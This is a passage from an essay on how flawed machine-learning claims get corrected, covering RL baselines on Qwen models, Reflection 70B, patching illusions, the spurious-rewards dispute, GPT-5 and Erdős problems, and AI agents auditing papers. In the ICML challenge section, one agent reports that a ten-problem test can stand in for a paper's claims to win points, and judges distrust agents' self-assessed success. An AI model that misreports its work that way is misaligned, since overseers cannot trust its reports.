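Most of the small replications used Qwen models because these were the best small models for mathematics. Base models normally need a prompt template, which is standard text around the question that makes it look like the start of a conversation. Without one, they tend to continue the question instead of answering it. Qwen2.5 models were unusual in that they answered every time without a template, and Liu and colleagues found that their scores depended heavily on the format. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks before any RL.

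| How the question was put | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| After four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Alibaba has said that it trained the Qwen2.5-Math base models partly on question-and-answer data from its chat models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models saw each question joined directly to its answer, so a bare question is the most familiar prompt and adding a template hurts performance. Open weights let them find this odd behavior, but they could not confirm the explanation because the training text isn't public.

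How much RL appears to improve a model depends on the prompt template used for the baseline. Given suitable practice questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached around 40% after training with any of the templates or with none. That is about 32 points above its starting score with R1-Zero's template, but only about 7 above its starting score with the question alone. Much of the apparent learning was therefore the model recovering from a drop in performance that the template had caused.

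The gain from Zeng and colleagues' replication shrinks in the same way. They reported an improvement of nearly 20 points over the base model. When Liu and colleagues tested the trained model themselves, it averaged 46.6%, only about 8 points above the untrained model's score on bare questions. The gain was real, but less than half as large as first reported.

Other models behave very differently. The same RL method raised the score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 from 3.3% to only 6.8%. When Liu and colleagues first trained Llama on more mathematical text, RL raised its score from 6.0% to 14.8%. When they also included questions joined to their answers, as they thought Qwen's training data had, the score rose from almost zero to 20.7%. How much RL can achieve evidently depends heavily on the base model's training data. Other researchers later found that even random rewards could raise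 Qwen's scores, which would have been hard to predict from experiments on Llama.

Ten teams that all train Qwen models have therefore run something closer to one experiment than to ten. Their code, data and computers may differ, but they share the model, which seems to matter most. This is also a problem for people who correct claims. The February critics got their most vivid evidence from Qwen too, and their correction held up because DeepSeek's own base model later gave the same result. If it hadn't, a well-publicized correction based on small models would have been wrong about the large one.

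Experiments on small models are much better at showing that an explanation is possible than at showing how much it explains. For example, an experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model is enough to demonstrate that dividing by length makes wrong answers longer, but not to measure how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers came from that.

### Does the model match its advertisement?

Published weights also allow a much simpler check, which is to run the model and see whether it gets the scores its maker claimed. On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of a New York startup called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama trained to review its own answers before giving them. He called it "the world's top open-source model" and advertised scores that included 89.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

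The downloadable version failed its first independent test two days later. According to VentureBeat (2024), the testing organization Artificial Analysis found that it scored the same on MMLU as the older Llama 3 and well below Llama 3.1, the model Shumer said it came from. Someone else compared the model with both versions of Llama and concluded that it was a modified Llama 3. Outsiders can't check a model's origin this way if its maker offers it only as a service.

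Shumer replied that the upload of the weights had gone wrong and gave a few testers access to a version on a private server. Artificial Analysis got better results from that version, though they still fell short of the claims, and noted that it could not verify which model it was testing. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), users found signs that the service was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI ran the service, denied this. Testing the uploaded weights had taken two days, but the dispute about the server was never clearly resolved.

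In early October Chaudhary published a postmortem, along with weights, training data and evaluation code. A bug in the original evaluation had inflated some of the scores, as VentureBeat (2024) reported. By Chaudhary's new figures, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.8% on the MATH benchmark and from 99.2% to 95.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Two of the six scores, including MMLU, rose slightly. Shumer conceded that the model had not reached the scores originally reported.

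Some skeptics were not satisfied, and one Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to match HyperWrite's original account. The objection is fair whether or not HyperWrite did this, because weights released in October can't prove what a server was running in September. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. If HyperWrite had published one for its internal model at launch, the checksum would have settled the matter.

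### Changing what happens inside a model

Interpretability researchers also need weights so that they can change a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, while it runs. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes to match. Subspace patching copies only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers. Even if this changes the output as expected, the model may not store the relevant information along that direction.

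In November 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how the conclusion can fail. The problem appears even in a network with three internal numbers. For an input *x*, the three numbers are *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number equals the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the input affects the output only through the third.

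An input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Suppose we patch from the second run into the first, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The patch raises their sum from 3 to 5 by adding 1 to each, giving (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, which misleadingly suggests that the patch found where the network keeps its input. The size of the patch depends on the first number, which the network ignores, and the output changes only because the patch raises the second number, which stays at 0 without the patch.

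Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that runs on a laptop. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found a direction in one layer that seemed to control which name the model produced, but most of its effect vanished when they removed the part that could not affect later layers. A direction elsewhere in the model passed this test. The method could therefore still find real mechanisms, but a successful patch was no longer enough to show that it had found one.

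Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the criticized technique, published a reply eight weeks later. They argued that the definition of an "illusion" was too broad, since it also covered explanations that anyone would accept, and that the examples in GPT-2 came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The first argument has some merit. The layers in question compress 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Nearly any direction a search finds will lie partly in those dimensions, so this can't be enough to make a direction an illusion.

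Both groups could run the same small model, so neither had to trust the other's measurements. They disagreed about what should count as an explanation, and more experiments on GPT-2 could not settle that by themselves. The exchange led to the modest practical advice that a researcher who finds a direction by patching should also check that the model uses it in normal operation.

A more recent case comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into thousands of "features", few of which are active at once. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature and then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In January 2025 Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied the tool to Pythia, a family of open models, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.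 The random copies had learned nothing, but their features received similar scores. High scores were therefore weaker evidence than they had seemed that the tool was uncovering concepts a model had learned.

The likely reason is that a random network still receives real text, so a feature can follow a particular word without the network having learned anything about it. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but the result shows that the score needs a baseline, as a gain from RL does, and that a random network is a suitable one. Pythia's weights had been public since 2023, so lack of access did not delay the comparison.

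## What do preprints, forums and social media add?

Preprints, forums and social media each help with a different part of correction that access alone doesn't provide. Preprints and blog posts let a critic publish without waiting for peer review. Forums give readers a place to test whether the critic is right. Social media mostly matters earlier, because it determines which claims people examine closely enough to doubt. All of them played a part in a dispute that began in May 2025 over whether random rewards can make a language model better at mathematics.

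### Rewards from a coin flip

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B much better at mathematics even when the rewards did not depend on whether its answers were right. In the most extreme version, each answer received a reward of 0 or 1 at random. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, compared with about 29 points when only correct answers were rewarded. The claim first appeared on a blog on May 27.

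Shao and colleagues suspected that random rewards improved the model because of a safeguard called clipping. Otherwise, the rewards should have no effect on average, because GRPO compares answers with one another and random rewards push any kind of answer up as often as down. In each round of updates, clipping stops GRPO from raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token that starts at 2% hits that limit at 2.4%, but a token that starts at 85% never hits it, since it would have to reach 102%. Clipping therefore limits rare tokens but not common ones, and training drifts toward whatever the model already tends to do. With clipping switched off, the average gain disappeared, though some runs still improved by luck.

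Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code, and then predicted its output. This habit mattered because answers with code were right 61% of the time, against 28% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 96%. Llama and OLMo models had no such useful habit and mostly gained little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues meant this largely as a warning about RL studies that tested only Qwen models. When they tried two of the proposed methods on other models, the gains often did not appear.

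### A correction made from published numbers

Within days, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu posted a critique of seven popular RL papers on a web page. The seven included *Spurious Rewards*, a paper about training a model on a single example, and three about using the model's own confidence as the reward.

Without running any models, the critics compared the starting scores in the seven papers with scores for the same untrained models in Alibaba's official publications or in an independent re-evaluation from April. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the re-evaluation reported 64.3%, while *Spurious Rewards* reported 49.4%. The table applies the higher baseline to the gains the critics quoted.

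| What earned a reward | Reported gain (points) | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2% | 13.9 |
| Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer | 26.5 | 75.9% | 11.6 |
| Answers matching a known wrong answer | 24.6 | 74.0% | 9.7 |
| Correct answers to one single problem | 24.4 | 73.8% | 9.5 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
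| Any answer in the required box | 16.4 | 65.8% | 1.5 |

Subtracting the same 14.9 points from every row also changes how the rewards compare. Random rewards had seemed to produce about three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, and now they produce less than half. The smallest gain falls to 1.5 points, which could easily be noise, because a score near 65% on only 500 problems has a standard error of about two points.

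In many cases, Chandak and colleagues found that the trained model scored below the untrained model's proper baseline. They suspected ordinary testing problems, such as an unsuitable temperature, too short a limit on answer length, or a program that failed to recognize correct answers in an unexpected format. They also conceded that some comparisons were not fully fair, because Alibaba had shown its models a few worked examples first and the RL papers had not.

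A conference would have taken months to review either the claim or the critique. Shao and colleagues posted their paper to a preprint server only on June 12, when the critique was already about two weeks old. Numbers published this fast may still be changing. At launch, coauthor Nathan Lambert put the gain from random rewards at 15.8 points in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, while the version that the critics quoted reported 21.4. The June preprint reports 65.0% for the model halfway through its training, so Lambert's figure may come from a shorter run. That run would have gained almost nothing over a baseline of 64.3%.

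### An objection from a reader

Chandak and colleagues also posted the critique on a discussion forum, where a reader checked their most important number against Alibaba's own report. The report gave the untrained model 55.4% on MATH, so 49% seemed believable to the reader. The critics replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test set, not the 500-problem version. Two other RL studies had also measured the untrained model at about 64% on those 500 problems.

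The reader's other objection was harder to answer. The critics had taken the baseline from one test setup and the final score from another. If the better setup added 15 points to the untrained model, it might add 15 points to the trained one as well. The trained model would then score about 86%, and the gain would still be 21 points. If it helped only the untrained model, the gain would shrink to 6.5 points. The published numbers are consistent with both possibilities.

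To tell them apart, someone needed the trained weights so they could run the trained and untrained models through the same test. As far as the critics knew, none of the papers had released those weights. The reader, who had first taken the critique to mean that the RL results were probably wrong, now concluded that the papers had not given enough evidence for them, and the critics agreed.

A few comments had reduced the correction to a weaker but more accurate claim. A good peer reviewer might have raised the same objection, but in private and much later. On the forum, anyone who found the critique could also read what was wrong with the stronger version.

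The critics kept one argument that did not depend on the missing weights. If changing the prompt or temperature can raise a model's score about as much as RL does, a higher score after RL is poor evidence that RL taught the model to reason.

### What the authors found next

The June 12 preprint contained experiments that bear directly on that argument. Shao and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same 500 problems with five different prompts.

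| Prompt | Score before any RL | Answers the scoring program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default, used in the main experiments | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| A prompt from another RL study | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| The prompt from the April re-evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| A paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

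The critics were right about the baseline. The untrained model could score above 60% with a prompt that other researchers already used. With a paragraph of meaningless Latin before the question, it came within two points of the model trained on random rewards. Most meaningless prompts probably don't work this well, since Shao and colleagues note that randomly picked ones don't always help. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15 points to 64.4%, compared with a gain of 21.4 points from training on random rewards.

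The results gave less support to the critics' suspicion about formatting. "Math Problem:" produced the fewest readable answers but still scored higher than the default prompt, and the placeholder text scored higher than the re-evaluation's prompt even though its answers were harder to read. Something other than formatting must explain much of the difference, and the Python habit is a good candidate.

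Shao and colleagues then trained the model separately with each of the five prompts. Three of them, including the default, led to similar final scores, even though the starting scores had ranged from 49.4% to 63.2%. They presented this as a sign that their results did not depend on the prompt. It also partly answers the forum reader, because a better prompt evidently did not add a constant 15 points before and after training. The gain was therefore smaller when the model started from a fair baseline. The reader had wanted a slightly different test, which was to measure a single trained model with both prompts.

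That test became possible at about the same time, when the Spurious Rewards team linked to released models and training logs in a follow-up post. In the preprint, Shao and colleagues had repeated the single-example method on Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, and reached 54.8%. When they tested the weights that the method's inventors had released, they got 71.2%. Without those weights, a reader might have concluded that the method barely worked on that model, when the likelier cause of the lower score was a difference in training settings.

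Later work has made the broad claim look even narrower. Random rewards had added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but no reward other than correct answers added more than 4.5 on AIME 2025, a competition held after every model in the study had been released. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) similarly found that only accurate rewards helped on problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, linked the conflicting RL results to how well a model already fits the task. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputed the clipping explanation and found similar gains in a Llama model, which Qwen's Python habit does not easily explain. Researchers still don't agree on why random rewards help.

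Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, and ICML, another of the field's largest conferences, accepted it that year. The ICML abstract of *Spurious Rewards* still reports the 21.4-point gain. It now adds that such gains can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and the accompanying summary recommends random rewards as a control for other RL experiments. The dispute does little to weaken that recommendation, because the choice of baseline hardly matters if a new method can't beat random rewards on the same model with the same prompt.

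### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The RL critique required some knowledge of the field and a patient reading of seven papers. In October 2025, one person was able to make another correction on social media because they knew what a word meant.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand unsolved problems in scattered papers and letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. On Friday, October 17, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted on X about GPT-5's success with some of these problems. About 100,000 people saw the post, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim then grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science,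 wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil's was false. Bloom replied on X that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot quotes him explaining that "open" on his site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", and GPT-5 had found such papers. The objections came within hours, and Bubeck backtracked the next day. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

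The correction depended on the claim reaching Bloom, which was likely once 100,000 people had seen the post. Nobody needed code, weights or a GPU to correct it. But social media also helped create the error, because people dropped the qualification from a careful statement as they repeated it.

The correction was about ten particular problems and showed very little about what AI would soon be able to do. Some commentators drew larger conclusions from it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "fuzzier". AI has since solved open Erdős problems. On January 4, 2026, eleven weeks after Weil's post, two hobbyists used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier solution. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known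 Erdős problems (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### A forum of people who know the literature

In August 2025 Bloom had added a comment section to every problem's page. Early on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, used it to post a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto agreed, said it was the second time he had made the same mistake, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

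The mistake was the same as OpenAI's in October, and the correction took about as long, even though it came on a public holiday and no famous company was involved to attract attention. A small forum can correct a claim this quickly if its few readers know the subject well. People who follow the page for an obscure problem about sums of integers are unusually likely to know a 1977 paper about it.

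Readers also help when they look for an error and find none. A problem is open only if no solution exists anywhere in the literature, and no single person can check that. The claim about Problem 728 became more credible because people who had just caught a similar mistake looked for an earlier solution and did not find one. They had good reason to be suspicious. When a team led by Google DeepMind worked through 700 problems that the site listed as open, it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

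An exchange on the same forum also shows that a critic can be wrong. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted progress on Problem 1102 that he had made without AI. Later that day Terence Tao, probably the most famous living mathematician, replied that the argument had a flaw. They discussed it until Tao wrote that he now saw how the argument worked. If Tao had made the objection on X and van Doorn had answered somewhere else, many people would have seen only the objection, and most of them would have believed it.

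### Do corrections reach the people who saw the claim?

A few traces of the *Spurious Rewards* dispute suggest that criticism on social media reaches some online accounts of a paper but not others. Graphcore Research, a team at a chip company, warns readers twice about the baseline in its summary of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*. The team includes a column of adjusted gains, in which the gain from random rewards falls to about 5 points, and mentions that the criticism appeared in a short thread under the original post on X. Another online summary of Shao and colleagues' paper repeats the 21.4 points, calls the finding critical and gives it nine out of ten, without mentioning the dispute. As of March 2026, Lambert's launch article on Interconnects had no note about the dispute either.

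A handful of pages can't show how often this happens, but they do suggest that it helps to put a correction where people will see the claim. A reply directly under a post reaches readers who scroll down, while a critique on a separate web page reaches only those who look for it or follow the critics. Deleting a mistaken post stops the claim from spreading further, but it also hides the replies, and people who already believed the claim get no notice.

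Corrections can also change as people pass them on. The Decoder's report on the Erdős episode quoted Bloom as calling the OpenAI posts a "dramatic misinterpretation". Bloom had written "misrepresentation", a more serious charge.

### The claims that get no attention

Chandak and colleagues reported that the seven papers they examined each had between about 100 and 3,000 likes on X, and between 50,000 and 500,000 views. Choosing popular papers was sensible, since an error does more harm when more people see it, but it means that their findings are little evidence about RL papers in general. Shao and colleagues got their low baseline by using Alibaba's default prompt, which a popular RL program also uses by default. Less popular studies with the same defaults presumably started from the same low score, and most of them will never be critiqued individually.

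Popularity alone isn't enough to get a claim checked, though. Many people read the wrong KL formula, but it was dull and looked plausible. Results like learning from coin flips, or an ordinary compression program beating BERT, make people want to find the mistake. An error that slightly exaggerates an expected improvement can probably go unnoticed even when many people read the paper.

AI has made the shortage of readers worse. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI produced the proof, checked it and wrote it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. Barreto and Price also could not always verify their own results, but they found mathematicians willing to do it, which is hard to arrange for every 200-page manuscript.

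Critics also can't check results that nobody has made public. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote Tao's complaint about AI in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not". Readers can check every announced proof, find them all correct, and still greatly overestimate how often the method works. To measure the success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none.

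## How much faster are checks run by AI agents?

A coding agent can audit a paper's code in under an hour. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, measured a median of 40 minutes per paper when they repeatedly audited ten conference papers. The three MIT students took a day to publish their case against the GPT-4 exam paper, and the bugs in the human-feedback code took about a year to come to light. These times can't be turned into a speed ratio, because people and agents did not check the same papers, and for most of that year probably nobody was looking. Agents make the biggest difference for papers that nobody would otherwise check, because a check now takes so little effort that people don't need a reason to suspect a paper first.

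### From a paper to a verdict

In July 2026, the research site alphaXiv and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, invited people to have their coding agents try to reproduce papers accepted to ICML. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, describes the procedure.

The agent reads the paper and lists its major claims, giving each one a page in a public record called a logbook. It then looks for the paper's code, data and weights. If there is no code, it writes its own from the paper's description. It runs a small test to find bugs, then a larger experiment on rented chips. A program saves every command along with its output and running time, so readers don't have to rely on the agent's account. The agent then compares its result with the published one. In the guide's example of a success, the score is 0.841 against a reported 0.843. Finally, the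 agent publishes the logbook with all its scripts and files.

A second language model then judges each claim. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers told this judge not to trust the agents' own assessments of whether they had succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues took the same precaution in their own test of agents on 100 NeurIPS papers. Their judge traced each number back to the run that produced it and gave a score of zero if the agent had copied the number from the paper. Human graders who scored the same runs mostly agreed with the judge about which ones had succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

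### The ICML 2026 challenge

The challenge ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026. In those 19 days, 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, according to Hugging Face's report on the event, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid). The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for research on reproducibility, accepted 16 papers this year, though those papers had to pass a selection process that the logbooks did not.

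| Outcome in the ICML challenge | Papers | Share of papers examined |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 510 | 23% |
| Independent teams got conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

The groups overlap. Many checks were inconclusive, often because artifacts were missing or the tests were too small, so the other 49% of papers were not necessarily wrong.

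Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims, which works out to 16 per paper or 5.3 per logbook. The per-logbook figure is close to the average for the two leading contestants, so the total probably counts a claim again each time someone tested it.

A logbook earned two points for each claim it fully reproduced or fully falsified, one point for a reproduction at reduced scale, and nothing otherwise. Scoring full reproductions and falsifications equally was sensible because it gave agents no incentive to confirm a false claim. But the scoring also rewarded volume. The winner published 363 logbooks and the runner-up, ProCreations, published 352. That is about 19 a day each, far more papers than one person could study closely.

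Money limited the size of the experiments. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants, and its *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* shows that all the places were taken by July 17. Salunkhe and colleagues assume that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, so $20 would buy ten hours. Even Liu and colleagues' inexpensive RL run took 216 GPU-hours, though on an older chip.

Some of the reduced-scale tests were therefore very small. In one logbook from the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, an agent gave a small closed model ten math problems. The model solved three, and no more when allowed several attempts. The agent wrote that this could substitute for testing the paper's claims, because most ICML papers on language models report gains in accuracy, reasoning or efficiency, and it predicted a point for each of two claims. The test could hardly have shown whether that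 particular paper was right.

The rules also let participants replace a closed model with an open one of similar ability. Hugging Face counted the result as a full reproduction unless the closed model was the paper's contribution. This made many more papers testable, but a failure with a substitute is weak evidence against the original result, because two models can respond very differently to the same method, as the RL experiments on Qwen and Llama show.

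### Two verdicts on the same claim

A user who replied to ProCreations had rebuilt the leaderboard from public data and found 405 claims that were marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The same judge, a model called GLM-5.2, had given every verdict. ProCreations earned points for 267 falsifications, and for 142 of them the judge had marked the same claim as verified in someone else's logbook.

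One of these was a mathematical statement about a range of values that included its upper limit, 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested the statement at exactly 2/3 and found that it failed. Another contestant's agent found that it held at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5. That agent also saw it fail at 0.66, but attributed the failure to the calculation converging slowly. The judge assessed each logbook on the evidence inside it, so it gave two opposite verdicts. The test at the limit was the better experiment, because one real counterexample refutes a general statement, however many other values satisfy it.

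Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification and found that some were wrong. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the agent had compared two running times in different units. Among the real errors, Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, code that optimized a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. Authors confirmed several of the findings and began correcting their papers.

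The challenge produced real corrections within weeks, mostly on papers that had no public controversy. But the 23% are papers that deserve a closer look. If they include the 242 papers with conflicting results, nearly half of the 23% also had a logbook that reported the opposite result.

### Can agents find what users found?

The ICML challenge had no answer key. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) created one from GitHub issues, the public reports people file about problems with a project's code. It collected 7,553 reports of problems reproducing 1,149 papers from three conferences. More than half concerned code that ran without errors but did not match the experiment the paper described.

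Li and colleagues gave an agent each paper and its code but hid the users' reports. If a problem had since been closed, the agent got the code as it stood just before the report. It had to find problems by reading, because it could not run anything or search the internet. Another language model then compared the agent's ten most likely problems with the users' reports. A match was exact if the agent found the same problem with the same trigger, and related if, for example, it found a different fault in the same part of the evaluation. The table gives results for the 280 papers from ICLR 2026.

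| Model | Reports matched exactly | Reports matched exactly or loosely | Papers with at least one exact match | Papers with at least one match of either kind | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.4% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 89.7% | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 54.1% | 52.0% | 86.5% | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.3% | 53.1% | 47.6% | 89.0% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 13.4% | 43.4% | 33.0% | 82.1% | $0.22 |

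*ReproRepo* highlights GPT-5.5's most generous result, about 90%, in its abstract, but the model pinpointed only a quarter of the individual problems. Still, for about a dollar it could usually direct a person to the right part of an unfamiliar project, and finding that part is often the slowest step in reading someone else's code.

Li and colleagues also report false positive rates of 1.4% to 3.5%, but these rates cover only one kind of false positive. They took 150 problems that programmers had fixed, gave the agents the repaired code, and counted how often an agent still reported the old problem. Any other problems an agent wrongly reported didn't count. The test also included only papers with at least one reported problem, so it didn't measure how agents behave when there is nothing to find.

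### Do repeated runs agree?

If the same agent checks the same paper twice and reaches different conclusions, at least one of them is wrong. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) tested for such disagreement with four papers, each replicated three times without the authors' code. According to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, all 12 runs finished and matched all 158 of their targets.

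But the agent chose the targets itself, and its instructions were to keep working until it had matched them all. The runs differed in how they divided the papers into targets, how close they came to the published numbers, and what they counted as a match. This setup is good for rebuilding a method that works but poor for discovering that a published number is wrong, because the agent responds to every mismatch by trying again.

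Dong and colleagues had agents look for problems. In three audits of the same 39 results, the agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 that the authors needed to explain or repair. The totals are fairly close, though the audits could still have disagreed about which results had problems. When the researchers withheld the authors' notes about how to run the code, the numbers rose to 28, 29 and 27.

The authors' notes explained some apparent problems, but instructions that make a check faster can also cause agents to miss errors. All three agents that had the notes followed an instruction to assemble one table's numbers from saved results, and they missed a real problem. An agent without the notes traced the numbers further back and found that the code generating the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

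People made the final decisions in this study and sometimes overruled the agent. In one case, the agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the same project.

### 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced in a widely shared post on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post said the project had audited 50,000 papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, pointed out that nearly all of them had received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and that this screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

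Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the errors in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 study of how the chemical makeup of galaxies changed over time. Its authors said their simulations matched observations. Claude objected that the match depended on mixing different calibrations, which are ways of converting measurements into chemical abundances. Torrey thought their wording was perhaps generous but that they had evidence for it. Claude's proposed correction relied heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid.

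Durrett concluded that many of the 872 entries were the AI's errors. A few entries about papers one expert happened to know can't show what share of the list is wrong, but they show that nobody with the relevant expertise had checked even the first entry before the total was published.

Other audits have done much better. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare papers with their code, then used a second check to try to refute each finding. Eleven machine learning researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged only two incorrect and another ten trivial. These findings are easy to verify because each cites a sentence in the paper and a line of code that contradicts it. But judging whether a simulation "matches" observations well enough requires knowing what astronomers normally accept.

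Even a fairly low error rate can produce many false accusations. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a GPT-5 system that looked for objective mistakes in AI papers, and experts confirmed 83.2% of the 316 they checked. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, according to the Chinese news article *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026). At these rates, it would make about four false accusations for every five papers.

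Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that, on test cases with one error each, the best automated checkers of policy research went from catching about 30% of errors to 99% in the 18 months to July 2026. That makes false alarms the more pressing problem, since a checker can catch every real error and still report many that don't exist.

### What still takes time

Agents shorten the check more than any of the other four steps in a correction. They also help people notice problems, because nobody has to be suspicious before a check is run. They help much less when artifacts are missing. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, the best agent reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and weights available, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code. None of the four models tested was among the strongest available, so these rates are probably out of date.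 A month before that study appeared, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) showed that a fairly small model trained specifically for replication could beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at it.

Better agents can write missing code, but they can't recover a model that no longer exists. 程 reports that an American company audited the papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026 and found that four depended on models that had gone offline. Released weights can make more checks possible. In the same audit, one paper advertised that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

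Compute limits checks of some claims but not others. Dong and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per result, and limits on time or resources prevented full reproduction of 68 out of 133. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, failed runs used an average of only 29% of their allotted chip time. The most common mistake, which more chips would not have fixed, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

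Once the artifacts are available and the experiment is affordable, the slowest part is finding someone qualified to decide whether a reported error is real. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A model can now produce such a list quickly, but economists would need far longer to check it. Newsroom America (2026) reported in November that Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers using language models could produce them faster than he could check them.

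Authors can do some of this work themselves, and they already know the paper. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and the mistakes in all five turned out to be real.

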